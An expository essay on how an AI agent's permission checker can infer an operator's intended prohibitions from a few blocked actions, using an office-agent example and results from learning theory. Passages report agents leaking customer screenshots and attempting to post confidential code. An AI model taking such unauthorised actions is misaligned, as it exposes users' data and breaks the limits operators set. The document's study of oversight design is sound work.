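# Inferring what an operator means to forbid from a few blocked actions

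## Three blocked actions and five rules that fit them

Inferring a prohibition from examples means working out, from a few actions someone has forbidden, what else that person would want to forbid. A new employee reprimanded for sending one draft to a journalist will draw some conclusion about other drafts and other journalists, and it may be wrong. AI systems now face the same problem, because companies let them send messages, move files and spend money, and the people in charge often set limits by forbidding particular actions. A system that reads those examples too broadly will refuse useful work, while one that reads them too narrowly will do what the person was trying to stop.

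An AI agent is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce further text in reply to what it receives. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe an agent as a language model paired with tools, which are functions that either gather information (reading an email) or change something in the world (executing a bank transfer). The agent works in a loop. The model emits a tool call, which is a request to run one tool with specific details, such as a recipient and an attachment. A surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then makes another call or ends the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition of an agent that it does this with little or no human oversight. Because nobody reads each email before the agent sends it, anyone who wants to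 limit what the agent does has to set the limit in advance.

The simplest device for that is a denylist, a list of actions that the software refuses while allowing everything else. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the company Anthropic, accepts deny rules, and according to Anthropic they block in every mode, including the one that bypasses other permission checks. A permission checker is a program, often a second language model, that examines each action the agent proposes and approves or blocks it, so it has to decide even about actions that nobody listed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that such a checker is the standard setting on the company's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

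### An office agent with 100 kinds of action

Suppose a company runs an office agent that can take 100 kinds of action. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that sets limits on what the system may do, has blocked three of them:

- emailing a customer list to an outside address
- posting a customer spreadsheet at a public link
- uploading a customer database to an outside server

The operator has given no reasons and has not marked any other action as forbidden or allowed. A candidate rule is any set of forbidden actions that contains all three blocked examples. Five candidates come to mind fairly easily, and they differ a good deal in size and in how they treat three other actions.

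| Rule | What it forbids | Kinds of action | Sending a brochure to a client | Analysing customer data internally | Sending customer data by a route not yet seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | Only the three blocked actions | 3 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| C | Customer data leaving the company | 10 | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| D | Any use of customer data | 20 | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
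| F | Any company file leaving the company | 25 | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| O | Anything sent outside | 50 | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |

A sensible operator could mean any of the five rules. L would suit an operator who wants to stop three specific incidents from recurring and is otherwise happy with the agent. An operator worried about customers' privacy would probably mean C, and one whose lawyers have said that no AI system may touch customer records would mean D. F fits a company worried about leaking its trade secrets. O fits a company that bought the agent for internal work and doesn't want it corresponding with anyone.

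Sending a file out of the company is one way of sending something outside, so F lies within O. C is the overlap of F and D, since an action falls under both exactly when it sends customer data out of the company. C is also the overlap of O and D, because customer data only leaves this company in files. The 100 kinds of action therefore fall into six groups: the 3 blocked ones, 7 other ways for customer data to leave, 10 internal uses of customer data, 15 ways of sending out files that hold no customer data, 25 ways of sending out something other than a company file (such as a reply confirming a meeting), and 40 internal actions that involve no customer data and that none of the five rules covers.

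Only F and O, the rules about what leaves the company, forbid sending a brochure to a client. They apply because a brochure is a company file and sending it takes it out of the company, even though the marketing department printed it for that purpose. Internal analysis of customer data, such as counting how many customers renewed last year, is forbidden only by D.

Only L permits the third test action, because it permits any leak by a method the operator has not yet blocked. Such leaks do happen. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, reports that coding agents put more than 13,000 screenshots into public repositories (online stores of program code), exposing customer records and unreleased product features. An operator who had blocked emailing, link-sharing and uploading customer files would not have blocked a screenshot. The four larger rules all forbid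 publishing a screenshot of a customer record. They split again on a screenshot of an unreleased feature, which is a company file with no customer information in it. F and O forbid publishing it, but C and D do not.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a similar example, adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own agents. To get help with debugging, an agent composed a command to post a script as a Gist, a web page for snippets of code. Anthropic's checker blocks this because the user may consider the contents confidential. In the office, the same decision would fit F or O. Under C, the agent could post the script if it held no customer data.

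### Two kinds of error

Over-blocking means stopping actions that the operator would have allowed. Under-blocking means letting through actions that the operator meant to forbid. Each has a rate:

false-block rate = allowed actions that the system blocks ÷ all allowed actions

miss rate = forbidden actions that the system approves ÷ all forbidden actions

"Allowed" and "forbidden" refer to what the operator intends, whatever the system does. The two rates have different denominators, so they need not add up to anything in particular. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, write the same definitions in symbols. For action number i, let yᵢ be 1 if the action lies outside what the user authorised and 0 if it doesn't, and let ŷᵢ be 1 if the checker blocks it and 0 if it approves. Then

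miss rate = Σ yᵢ(1 − ŷᵢ) ÷ Σ yᵢ

false-block rate = Σ (1 − yᵢ)ŷᵢ ÷ Σ (1 − yᵢ)

Anthropic calls the first of these the false-negative rate and the second the false-positive rate, which is the usual vocabulary for any detector.

Suppose the operator of the office agent in fact means C, so that 10 kinds of action are forbidden and 90 are allowed. Counting every kind of action once, a system that settles on each of the five rules gets these results:

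| Rule the system enforces | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| L | 7 of 10 (70%) | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 10 of 90 (11%) |
| F | 0 | 15 of 90 (17%) |
| O | 0 | 40 of 90 (44%) |

Here each wrong rule produces only one kind of error, because L lies inside C and the other three rules contain C. In other cases, a wrong rule can produce both kinds. If the operator means D and the system enforces O, the system approves 10 of the 20 forbidden kinds of action, all of them internal uses of customer data, and blocks 40 of the 80 allowed kinds. Both error rates are 50%, the same as deciding every action by coin toss would give on average, even though O fits all three blocked examples.

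Neither the over-blocking rate nor the under-blocking rate is very informative alone, because a system can get the first to zero by approving everything and the second to zero by blocking everything.

The false-block rate also depends on whether one counts kinds of action, as the table does, or the individual actions that an agent submits to its checker, as Yang and colleagues do. The second count is closer to what an operator would notice. Suppose the operator means C, the system enforces F, and in one week the agent proposes 200 allowed actions, of which 120 are brochure mailings and none of the others sends out a file. The false-block rate for that week is 60%, against 17% in the table, only because brochure mailings are common.

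The example treats each kind of action as either forbidden or allowed, a simplification that doesn't always hold in real systems. Tiffany and colleagues give the case of a tool that sends money. An agent should use it when the user has asked for a refund to the person who paid last week, but using it is theft when the user has only asked for a summary of the inbox. A fixed policy on that tool must either leave the theft possible or block the refund. If kinds are as coarse as "sending money", even a system that has learned everything the operator could say about kinds will still make some errors. The example stipulates that the office's 100 kinds of action are fine enough to avoid this problem.

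### Why several rules always fit

In learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can conclude from data, a positive example is a member of the set to be learned. Here that set is the forbidden actions, so each action the operator has blocked is a positive example.

The five rules are only a sample of those that fit. Each of the 97 unlisted kinds of action could be forbidden or allowed independently of the others, so 2⁹⁷ rules, or about 1.6 × 10²⁹, fit the examples. Most are absurd, such as a rule that forbids the three blocked actions and booking meeting rooms on the second floor. More examples would reduce the number, but as long as one kind of action remains unlabelled, at least two rules will fit everything the learner has seen and differ on that action.

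A learner that gave all 2⁹⁷ candidate rules equal weight would put the chance that any unlisted action is forbidden at one half. For every rule that forbids sending the brochure, for example, there is another that is identical except for allowing it. The learner would also put the chance at one half for uploading the customer database to a second outside server, which nearly anyone would say the operator has already ruled out.

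This is a small instance of the no-free-lunch theorem in machine learning. *Limitations*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, explains that any two prediction methods beat each other on unseen cases equally often across all the functions consistent with any set of training examples, even if one method guesses at random. If every function is equally likely to be the true one, no method is better than any other. Learning still works, they write, because some functions are likelier than others, and a learner has to bring some view about which ones. They call such a view a bias, with no suggestion of unfairness.

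The first bias people try is to prefer the simplest rule that fits, but which rule is simplest depends on the vocabulary. Poole and Mackworth show this with three yes-or-no variables x, y and z. They define a second trio, where a is true when an odd number of x, y and z are true, b is true when exactly one of x and y is, and c is true when exactly one of y and z is. Both trios fully describe the same eight situations, and neither is inherently simpler. The condition "a" takes one letter in the new vocabulary but a large decision tree in the old one. Conversely, "y" takes one letter in the old vocabulary but becomes "an odd number of a, b and c are true" in the new one.

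The rule a learner infers for the office agent depends on the vocabulary it uses to describe actions. If it can describe what an action contains and whether that content leaves the company, it can state C in a few words. With only tool names, it would need a long list of special cases for C, if it could express the rule at all, and a far simpler rule would be to block the email, link-sharing and upload tools altogether. This sixth rule fits the three examples as well as the other five do, but it would also stop the agent from emailing colleagues.

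People can work out a rule from examples because they already know a great deal. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines a father who bares his head on entering a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy could wonder whether he must use the same hand, move at the same speed, or put his hat under the seat. Hart phrases the boy's question as "In what ways must my conduct resemble his to be right?" The boy answers it using common sense and his knowledge of churches and the sort of thing adults care about, none of which is in the demonstration.

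An AI system given three blocked actions is in the boy's position. General knowledge is enough for it to work out that a second outside server is no better than the first, but helps less where reasonable operators differ. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a survey of 21 permission systems for agents, Michael and Roesner (2026) consider a policy that lets passport details go only to recognised airlines. The policy is too strict for a traveller who uses a specialist booking service and too permissive for one who never wants the details shared. The system can't work out which traveller it is working for from knowledge about passports alone.

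Makers of permission checkers therefore build in assumptions. In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic tells organisations to list the repositories, storage and web domains they trust, and the checker treats sending data to any destination not on that list as a possible leak. This cautious assumption is a bias in Poole and Mackworth's sense.

The operator can reduce the guesswork by stating the rule in words. Hart's other father tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church, so the son doesn't have to work out which features of a demonstration matter. But operators often don't state their rules. Yang and colleagues examined 143 actions in which coding agents went beyond what the user had authorised. Of these, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

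Hart goes on to argue that rules stated in words also leave some cases unsettled. A rule against vehicles in the park plainly covers cars and buses, but it may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. The wording is only part of the difficulty. The people who made the rule never thought about toy cars, so they never decided how much quiet they would give up for the children's fun, and they have to choose when the case comes up. The office example assumes that the operator already has one of the candidate rules in mind, which seems fair for most of the 100 kinds of action. It may not be fair for the screenshot, because an operator who has never pictured an agent taking screenshots may have no view on them yet for the system to infer.

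## What forbidden examples alone can establish

Suppose the operator does have a definite rule in mind and keeps blocking actions instead of stopping at three. The system gets an unlimited supply of forbidden examples but is never told that anything is allowed. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that, for some quite simple classes of rules, no system can eventually work out every rule in the class from such examples.

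### Gold's theorem

Gold was interested partly in how children learn to speak. They hear plenty of sentences, but it is often thought that they get little or no information about which strings of words are not sentences. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes Gold's model. A learner receives an endless sequence of examples from the set to be learned, in any order and with any repetitions, in which every member of the set appears at least once. After each example, the learner names a rule. It succeeds if from some point on it always names the same correct rule, even if it doesn't know that it has reached that point. Gold called this identification in the limit. A learner identifies a whole class of rules if it succeeds for every rule in the class and every such sequence.

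The theorem requires infinitely many possible actions, so this example replaces the 100 kinds with an endless list of outside addresses that could receive customer data, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The rule class contains every finite list of forbidden addresses, plus one rule that forbids all the addresses.

Without the further rule the class would be easy. The learner could name exactly the addresses blocked so far, and once the last address on the operator's list had come up it would be right for good. With that one rule added, no learner can identify the class. The argument, as Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, lays it out, builds a sequence of examples that defeats any learner one cares to pick:

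1. Block address 1 over and over. The operator might mean only the list {1}, so a learner that can identify every finite list must at some point name {1}.
2. Now block address 2 as well, and keep repeating both. Everything so far fits the list {1, 2}, so the learner must at some point name that.
3. Go on to address 3, then 4, each time waiting until the learner names the list so far.
4. The resulting sequence contains every address, so it is a proper presentation of the rule that forbids them all. But the learner has changed its answer infinitely often and never settles on that rule.

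A learner can escape the trap by guessing "all addresses" at some point. But if it guesses this after seeing addresses 1 to 50, it will be wrong when the operator meant only those 50. No later example will correct it, because every address on the shorter list is also on the longer one. This asymmetry doesn't depend on the list being infinite, so it applies to the office too. If the system's rule is too narrow, the next leak the operator blocks will reveal the mistake, but blocked actions can never reveal that a rule is too broad.

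Johnson's article is mostly about how often people misread the theorem. The theorem depends on which candidates contain others, though some readers took it to be about the complexity of individual languages. An infinite class in which no two rules share a member is trivial to learn, however complicated each rule is, because one example identifies the rule. The theorem also applies to every learner, including those that prefer simpler or more general rules, though other readers thought such preferences would let a learner escape it.

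Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that a learner can identify a class of rules exactly when every rule in it has a telltale and some procedure lists the members of each telltale. A telltale of a rule R is a finite set T of actions forbidden by R such that no rule in the class contains T and lies strictly inside R. The rule forbidding every address has no telltale, because any finite set of addresses is itself a rule in the class and lies strictly inside it. Where telltales exist, the learner can go down a numbered list of the rules and choose the first one that contains all the examples and whose telltale has already appeared among them. The learner therefore doesn't choose a broad rule until it has seen a set of examples that no narrower rule inside the broad one fully contains.

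The five office rules all have telltales, as the rules in any finite class do. For C, one blocked action outside L, such as publishing a screenshot of a customer record, is enough because L is the only rule strictly inside C. D needs a blocked internal analysis, F a blocked brochure, and O something like a blocked meeting confirmation. Angluin's learner therefore outputs L after the original three examples and switches to C when the operator blocks the screenshot.

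That day may be a long way off, and identification in the limit sets no deadline. Johnson points out that with a deadline, almost no class could be identified. If two rules share some members, the first n examples may all come from the shared part, however large n is, and the learner can then only guess which rule is the true one. D and O share the ten ways of exporting customer data. If an operator means D but the agent never attempts an internal analysis, the operator could block exports for years without giving the system any reason to choose D over O.

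Recent work on language models shows that a learner can sometimes find new examples of what a rule covers even when it cannot identify the rule. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, for any countable collection of infinite candidate sets, a learner can eventually produce new members of the true set without mistakes and without having to know which set that is. However, it may miss some members. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that, for a large class of language models, producing all the unseen members and nothing else is impossible for most collections, but becomes possible if the learner also gets negative examples. For the office, this suggests looking for further actions that the system can be sure are forbidden, and accepting that it will miss others.

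### Probably approximately correct

The other way to ask for less is to tolerate some error. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the learner has to be nearly right most of the time. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, define the version with positive examples only, which goes as follows in the terms used here. Let 𝒟 be the distribution of the actions that the agent proposes, so that common actions have high probability. The operator's rule is R. The learner receives n independent examples from 𝒟 restricted to R, that is, n forbidden actions, each turning up as often as it does among all the forbidden actions proposed. It returns a set H of actions to block. Its error is the probability that H and R disagree about an action from 𝒟:

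error = p × miss rate + (1 − p) × false-block rate

where p is the share of proposed actions that are forbidden, and both rates count individual actions. A class is learnable if for every ε and δ between 0 and 1 there is a number n such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε. The same n has to work for every rule in the class and every distribution 𝒟.

The error rate alone can mislead an operator. If one proposed action in 100 is forbidden, a system that blocks nothing has an error rate of 1% and a miss rate of 100%. Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper is usually credited with PAC learning, but it used a different definition that avoids this problem. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) describes Valiant's learner as one that saw only positive examples, could ask about particular cases, and had to produce a set with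 no over-blocking and a miss rate of at most ε.

### The closure learner

A simple way to avoid over-blocking is to block only the actions that every candidate rule in the class forbids. Learning theorists call this set of actions the closure of the examples, and a system that blocks exactly the closure is a closure learner.

If the operator's rule R is in the class, the closure learner never over-blocks. The operator blocked the examples because they fall under R, so R contains them all and is one of the candidate rules. Every candidate rule forbids every action in the closure, so R does too. A learner that also blocks an action outside the closure loses this guarantee, because some candidate rule allows that action and the examples give no reason to exclude that rule.

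What the closure is depends on which rules are in the class. For the three blocked examples in the office, and an operator who in fact means C, the results are these, counting every kind of action once:

| Rules in the class | Closure | Kinds of action blocked | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2⁹⁷ that fit | L | 3 | 70% | 0 |
| L, C, D, F, O | L | 3 | 70% | 0 |
| C, D, F, O | C | 10 | 0 | 0 |
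| D, F, O | C | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| F, O | F | 25 | 0 | 17% |
| O | O | 50 | 0 | 44% |

Adding a rule to the class can only shrink the closure, since there is one more set to intersect. So the more rules a learner considers possible, the fewer actions it can block with certainty. If the class contains every conceivable rule, the closure learner blocks only the three listed actions, just as an ordinary denylist would.

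Removing L from the class increases the number of kinds the system blocks from 3 to 10 and reduces its miss rate from 70% to zero, even though the three examples stay the same. The reason for removing L therefore has to come from somewhere other than the examples, such as a belief that nobody would object to these three exports and accept the other seven. If an operator did mean exactly L, the system would now wrongly block 7 of the 97 allowed kinds. The guarantee covers only operators whose rule is in the class, so it fails in the last two rows of the table, where C is missing.

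C is missing from the fourth row too, but the learner still ends up with C as the overlap of D and F, so the closure need not be a rule in the class. If the operator later says that brochures are allowed, that rules out F and O, leaves only D, and doubles the number of kinds that are certainly forbidden from 10 to 20. This can't happen in a class where every intersection of rules is also a rule. The closure is then the smallest candidate rule, and an allowed example never removes it, because the closure lies inside the operator's own rule.

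### How many examples it takes

The closure learner's weakness is under-blocking, and in a simple case we can calculate how many examples it needs. Suppose the operator forbids the agent from emailing clients during one unbroken stretch of the day, and the system has to learn the hours from blocked emails. The rule class is all intervals of time, so the closure of a set of blocked emails is the interval from the earliest to the latest, because any interval that covers all of them must contain that one. If the operator means 19:00 to 23:00 and has blocked emails sent at 19:20, 20:05 and 21:40, the system blocks only from 19:20 to 21:40 and misses 100 of the 240 forbidden minutes.

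Now ask for a miss rate of at most ε. Starting from the beginning of the forbidden period, mark off a strip just long enough to hold a share ε/2 of the forbidden emails, and mark off another at the end. If at least one blocked email falls in each strip, the system misses at most ε/2 on either side, and the miss rate is at most ε. The chance that n independent examples all avoid the first strip is (1 − ε/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn/2). The same holds for the second strip, so the chance that either stays empty is at most 2e^(−εn/2). To bring this down to δ takes

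n ≥ (2/ε) ln(2/δ)

For 90% confidence of catching at least 90% of the forbidden emails (ε = δ = 0.1), the formula gives 20 × ln 20, or about 60 examples. This is somewhat more than needed. If no two emails go out at exactly the same moment, the chance that the miss rate exceeds ε with n examples is (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹(1 + (n − 1)ε), and 38 examples are enough.

Three examples fall far short of either figure. On average, the closure of n examples misses 2/(n + 1) of the forbidden emails, or half of them when n is three. The chance that the closure of three examples covers at least 90% of them is 2.8%. These results are for about the simplest class of rules, which has only two unknown numbers, and they assume the learner has been told the form of the rule.

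More complicated rules need more examples. If the operator's rule sets a lower and an upper limit on each of five quantities (the time, the size of the attachment, the number of recipients and so on), the same argument with ten strips gives (10/ε) ln(10/δ), or 461 examples. The general measure of complexity here is the VC dimension of the class of possible rules, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of actions if, for every subset, some rule in the class forbids the actions in that subset and allows the rest of the set. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For intervals it is 2, because an interval can contain both, either one or neither of two given times, but no interval contains the first and last of three times without the middle one.

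*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) states that when every intersection of rules is also a rule, the closure learner needs a number of examples proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, where d is the VC dimension. The five office rules form such a class and have VC dimension 1, so the expression is about 33 for ε = δ = 0.1. The class of all 2⁹⁷ rules has VC dimension 97, which raises it to about 993. Both figures are rough because they omit the constant of proportionality, but the second is about ten times the number of kinds of action in the office.

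These calculations also assume that the examples are independent draws from the forbidden actions. Three examples that an operator thinks up in advance do not come close to meeting this assumption, though blocks that accumulate as the agent works might.

### Which classes are learnable

In ordinary PAC learning, with allowed as well as forbidden examples, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. With forbidden examples alone, the condition is stricter, and a class is learnable exactly when the collection of all intersections of finitely many of its rules has finite VC dimension. Ben-David and colleagues credit this theorem to a 1989 thesis by Mihaly Gereb-Graus and note that it now appears as a textbook exercise. The closure learner can learn any class that meets the condition. The condition involves intersections because this learner's output is always an intersection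 of rules.

Intervals pass, because the intersection of two intervals is an interval (or empty). Half-planes are a natural class that fails. Suppose the operator forbids sending a file when a weighted sum of its sensitivity and its number of recipients exceeds a limit. If each action is plotted as a point, with sensitivity on one axis and recipients on the other, the forbidden actions are those on one side of a straight line. Half-planes have VC dimension 3, so they are easy to learn from both forbidden and allowed examples. But their finite intersections include all convex polygons, which can shatter any number of points on a circle, because a polygon with its corners at the chosen points leaves out all the others. The intersections therefore have infinite VC dimension.

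A simple example also shows the failure directly. Suppose N actions lie on a circle. A straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so any single action x might be the only one allowed. Suppose x makes up half of what the agent proposes, and the N − 1 forbidden actions split the other half evenly. The learner sees n forbidden examples, where N is far larger than n, and can't distinguish x from the many forbidden actions it hasn't seen. If it blocks a share q of the unseen actions, it blocks x with probability q, which adds q/2 to the expected error. It also misses about 1 − q of the forbidden actions, which adds (1 − q)/2. The total is about one half for any q. More examples don't help, because for any n, N can be far larger.

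Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, sum up the classical results by saying that "almost no interesting classes" are learnable in this way. Hanneke and colleagues proved that half-planes become learnable if the learner may also ask whether particular actions are forbidden. They also showed that such questions don't make every simple class learnable. If the operator forbids either all of infinitely many actions or all but one, the class has VC dimension 1, but the learner still can't meet Valiant's standard.

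### When the answer has to be a rule from the class

A closure learner only has to label each action "block" or "approve", which is all that a permission checker needs. But some systems have to write a rule down, perhaps in a policy language with a fixed set of options, so that the operator can read it and another program can enforce it. Learning theorists call a learner proper if it always outputs a rule from the class. Requiring this doesn't change which classes are learnable in ordinary PAC learning, but it does when the learner sees only positive examples. Nobody knew exactly how much for decades, until Ben-David and colleagues settled the question in June 2026 for learners that may use randomness.

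Their smallest example of the difficulty has two rules and three points, and it can be restated with office actions. Suppose the policy language can express only D and O, and every example so far is an export of customer data, which both rules forbid. In one scenario the operator means O, and half of the agent's proposed actions are internal analysis. In the other the operator means D, and half are brochure mailings. The remaining actions in both scenarios are exports, so the learner sees the same examples and can't tell which scenario it is in. If it answers D, it wrongly blocks the internal analysis, which is half of all actions in the first scenario. If it answers O, it wrongly blocks the brochure mailings, which are half of all actions in the second. An improper learner blocks only the exports and is right in both scenarios.

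So a proper learner has to answer with a rule that extends beyond the closure, which risks blocking actions the operator allows. Ben-David and colleagues found a condition that limits this risk, called uniform exterior separability. For every tolerance η, there must be a number M, depending only on η, such that any set of examples has a list of M candidate rules from the class where no action outside the closure falls under more than a share η of the rules. The learner picks one rule from the list at random, so any particular action that the operator allows has a chance of at most η of being blocked. A class is properly learnable from positive examples exactly when it satisfies this condition and has finite VC dimension.

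For instance, suppose a settings page lets the operator forbid email, forbid link-sharing, or forbid both along with contact to exactly one numbered outside address. The operator has blocked some emails and some shared links, and no address has come up. The closure is "email and link-sharing", which the page doesn't offer as a rule. The learner can forbid both and add an address picked at random from the first 1,000. The address will almost certainly be wrong, but any particular address has only a one in 1,000 chance of being picked. This class is a version of one that Ben-David and colleagues use to refute a 1987 conjecture by Natarajan, which implied that proper learning requires the closure to be in the class.

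The random choice matters because a learner that always added address 7 would fail for an operator whose agent writes mostly to address 7. In this class, a learner without a random number generator can still succeed by using the number of blocked emails among the examples, which varies by chance, to choose the address. Ben-David and colleagues prove that in other classes a randomised proper learner succeeds and no deterministic one does. The learner needs very few random bits, and the number grows roughly as d + log(1/(εδ)).

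This solution is neat as learning theory, but an operator might not like it. On reading the rule, the operator would find an address that nobody had mentioned, and the only justification for including it would be that the agent probably doesn't use it. Adding "email and link-sharing" to the options would be better where the policy language allows it.

*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) describes a class of VC dimension 2 for which the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute that a deterministic proper learner exists. The class needs a domain far larger than any list of actions, and the paper gives a complete characterisation for countable domains.

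### What a log of unlabelled actions adds

The half-plane argument relied on the learner not knowing that x made up half of the agent's work. A company could easily find this out from the agent's log of proposed actions, where it can see which actions are common even if nobody has marked which are forbidden. Learning from forbidden examples together with such a log is called learning from positive and unlabelled data.

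A log helps the learner tell when a rule is too broad. Suppose the log is a faithful sample of 𝒟, and among the rules that contain all the blocked examples, the learner chooses the rule H that covers the fewest logged actions. H then covers no more of the log than the operator's rule R does. The actions they share count equally toward both totals, so, sampling error aside, H wrongly blocks no more actions than it misses from R. With enough blocked examples and a finite VC dimension, H misses few actions, so it wrongly blocks few as well.

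If the agent in the office example also attempted 10 exports of customer data in the week it proposed 120 brochure mailings, then C covers 10 entries in the log and F covers 130. The learner therefore prefers C to F, even though no one has said that brochures are fine. With only three examples, however, it will prefer L to C for the same reason if L is in the class. The log helps the learner avoid rules that are too broad, but only more blocked examples can help it avoid ones that are too narrow.

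Real logs are seldom faithful samples. They may come from last year, or from another department. Lee and colleagues allow for this with a smoothness assumption. If 𝒟 is the distribution of the agent's actual actions and 𝒬 is that of the log, they require that for every set S of actions

𝒟(S) ≤ (1/σ) · 𝒬(S)^(1/q)

for known constants σ between 0 and 1 and q ≥ 1. Roughly, nothing that is common in practice may be very rare in the log. If half of the log comes from this agent and half from somewhere else, the condition holds with σ = 1/2 and q = 1. Under this assumption every class of finite VC dimension becomes learnable, half-planes included, with a number of blocked examples and logged actions on the order of

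(d + ln(1/δ)) / (εσ)^(2q)

up to logarithmic factors. For half-planes with ε = δ = 0.1 and q = 1 this comes to about 530 when the log is faithful (σ = 1) and about 2,100 when half of it is foreign. Picking just any rule that contains the blocked examples still fails, which is no surprise, since a rule forbidding everything would qualify. Their method searches for a suitable set by an iterative procedure, and the set it returns may lie outside the class. They show that under smoothness alone no proper learner would do.

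For an office agent, the assumption is plausible as long as its work doesn't change much. It fails when the agent starts to do something new. If the log contains no screenshots, 𝒬 gives them probability zero, and the inequality requires that the agent never take one. The log also contains no evidence about a new tool or a new way of leaking data.

### Learners that already know a good deal

Children learn languages mostly from hearing sentences, so there must be a gap between Gold's theorem and practice. Johnson attributes the gap to how the theorem defines success. The theorem requires a learner to reach exactly the right language from every possible sequence of examples, however unhelpful, but sets no time limit. A child has about five years to get close enough from ordinary speech. Neither kind of success implies the other. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's result that no accurate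 calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, which has not been a problem for people who make calculators.

Much the same is true of the PAC results. They require a single sample size n to work for every rule in the class and every distribution, and the bad cases are rather contrived. I know of no operator who forbids a whole ring of actions except for a single point that makes up half of the agent's work.

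A system with accurate information about what operators usually want can do well on ordinary cases, even in a class that is unlearnable in the worst case.

The theorems still apply to a system with such knowledge, since they cover learners with preferences too, but the knowledge changes which operators the system fails. Suppose it takes the three blocked exports to mean C, because most people who object to them are worried about customers' privacy. The guess is immediately right for operators who mean C. It is too narrow for an operator who means D, which the first blocked internal analysis will show. If the operator means L, the guess is too broad and will stay so no matter how many more actions the operator blocks. Whether C is a good guess depends on how common each kind of operator is and how much work the agent loses when the guess is wrong.

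## What the operator's choice of examples reveals

All three actions that the office operator blocked send customer data out of the company. If the operator had meant O, the rule against sending anything outside, there would have been 50 kinds of action to choose from, only ten of which involve customer data. Three picked at random would all have been customer-data exports with a probability of only 0.8%. This coincidence doesn't affect Gold's learner or the closure learner, which only check whether a rule contains the examples. A probabilistic learner can use it, provided the learner includes an assumption about how the operator chose the examples.

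*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates the reasoning with dice. A friend has dice with 6 to 10 sides, picks one, rolls it 12 times and gets a number below 6 every time. Any of the dice could have done this, but the six-sided one is the best guess because it would produce such a run about 460 times more often than a ten-sided one.

### Prior times likelihood

The calculation uses Bayes' rule. For a candidate rule h and a set of examples X,

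P(h | X) = P(X | h) × P(h) ÷ Σ P(X | h′) × P(h′)

P(h) is the prior, the probability the learner gives to h before seeing any examples. P(X | h) is the likelihood, the probability of getting these examples if h is the operator's rule. P(h | X) is the posterior, the probability the learner gives to h after seeing the examples. Dividing by the sum over every rule h′ in the class makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

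Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, use this rule to explain how people learn a new word's meaning from a few of the things it names. They assume strong sampling, which means that the examples are drawn independently and at random from the set to be learned. If an operator's rule forbids K kinds of action, each kind has a 1/K probability of being drawn, so the rule's likelihood given n examples is (1/K)ⁿ if it forbids all of them and zero otherwise. They call the result the size principle. Among rules that fit the examples, those that forbid fewer kinds of action have a higher likelihood, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

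Suppose the agent considers only the five office rules. It thinks operators very rarely mean a bare list, so it gives L a prior of 0.001 and divides the rest equally among the other four.

| Rule | Kinds of action | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 3 | 0.001 | 1/27 | 0.0000370 | 11% |
| C | 10 | 0.24975 | 1/1,000 | 0.0002498 | 74% |
| D | 20 | 0.24975 | 1/8,000 | 0.0000312 | 9% |
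| F | 25 | 0.24975 | 1/15,625 | 0.0000160 | 5% |
| O | 50 | 0.24975 | 1/125,000 | 0.0000020 | 0.6% |

The fifth column adds up to 0.000336, and dividing each entry by that total gives the posterior. L has by far the highest likelihood, because an operator who meant L would have had almost nothing else to block, but its prior is 250 times lower than C's. C is the smallest of the rules to which the agent gave a substantial prior.

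Xu and Tenenbaum's learner judges a new action by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the rules that cover it. Sending customer data by a new route falls under every rule except L, so the agent gives an 89% chance that the operator would forbid it. The chance is 9% for internal analysis of customer data, 5% for mailing a brochure, and 0.6% for confirming a meeting with a client. Whether 9% is enough to justify blocking depends on how much harm would come from blocking a permitted action and from allowing a forbidden one.

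Blocked actions can therefore count against a rule that is too broad, even though they can never contradict it. Each further customer-data export that the operator blocks makes O five times less probable relative to C, so ten of them make it nearly ten million times less probable. If L is the true rule, blocked actions count against C in the same way. If the operator blocks three more actions, all of the original three kinds, the probability of L rises to 84%. If the fourth blocked action is instead a screenshot of a customer record, L is impossible and the probability of C rises to 92%.

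### The prior on the bare list

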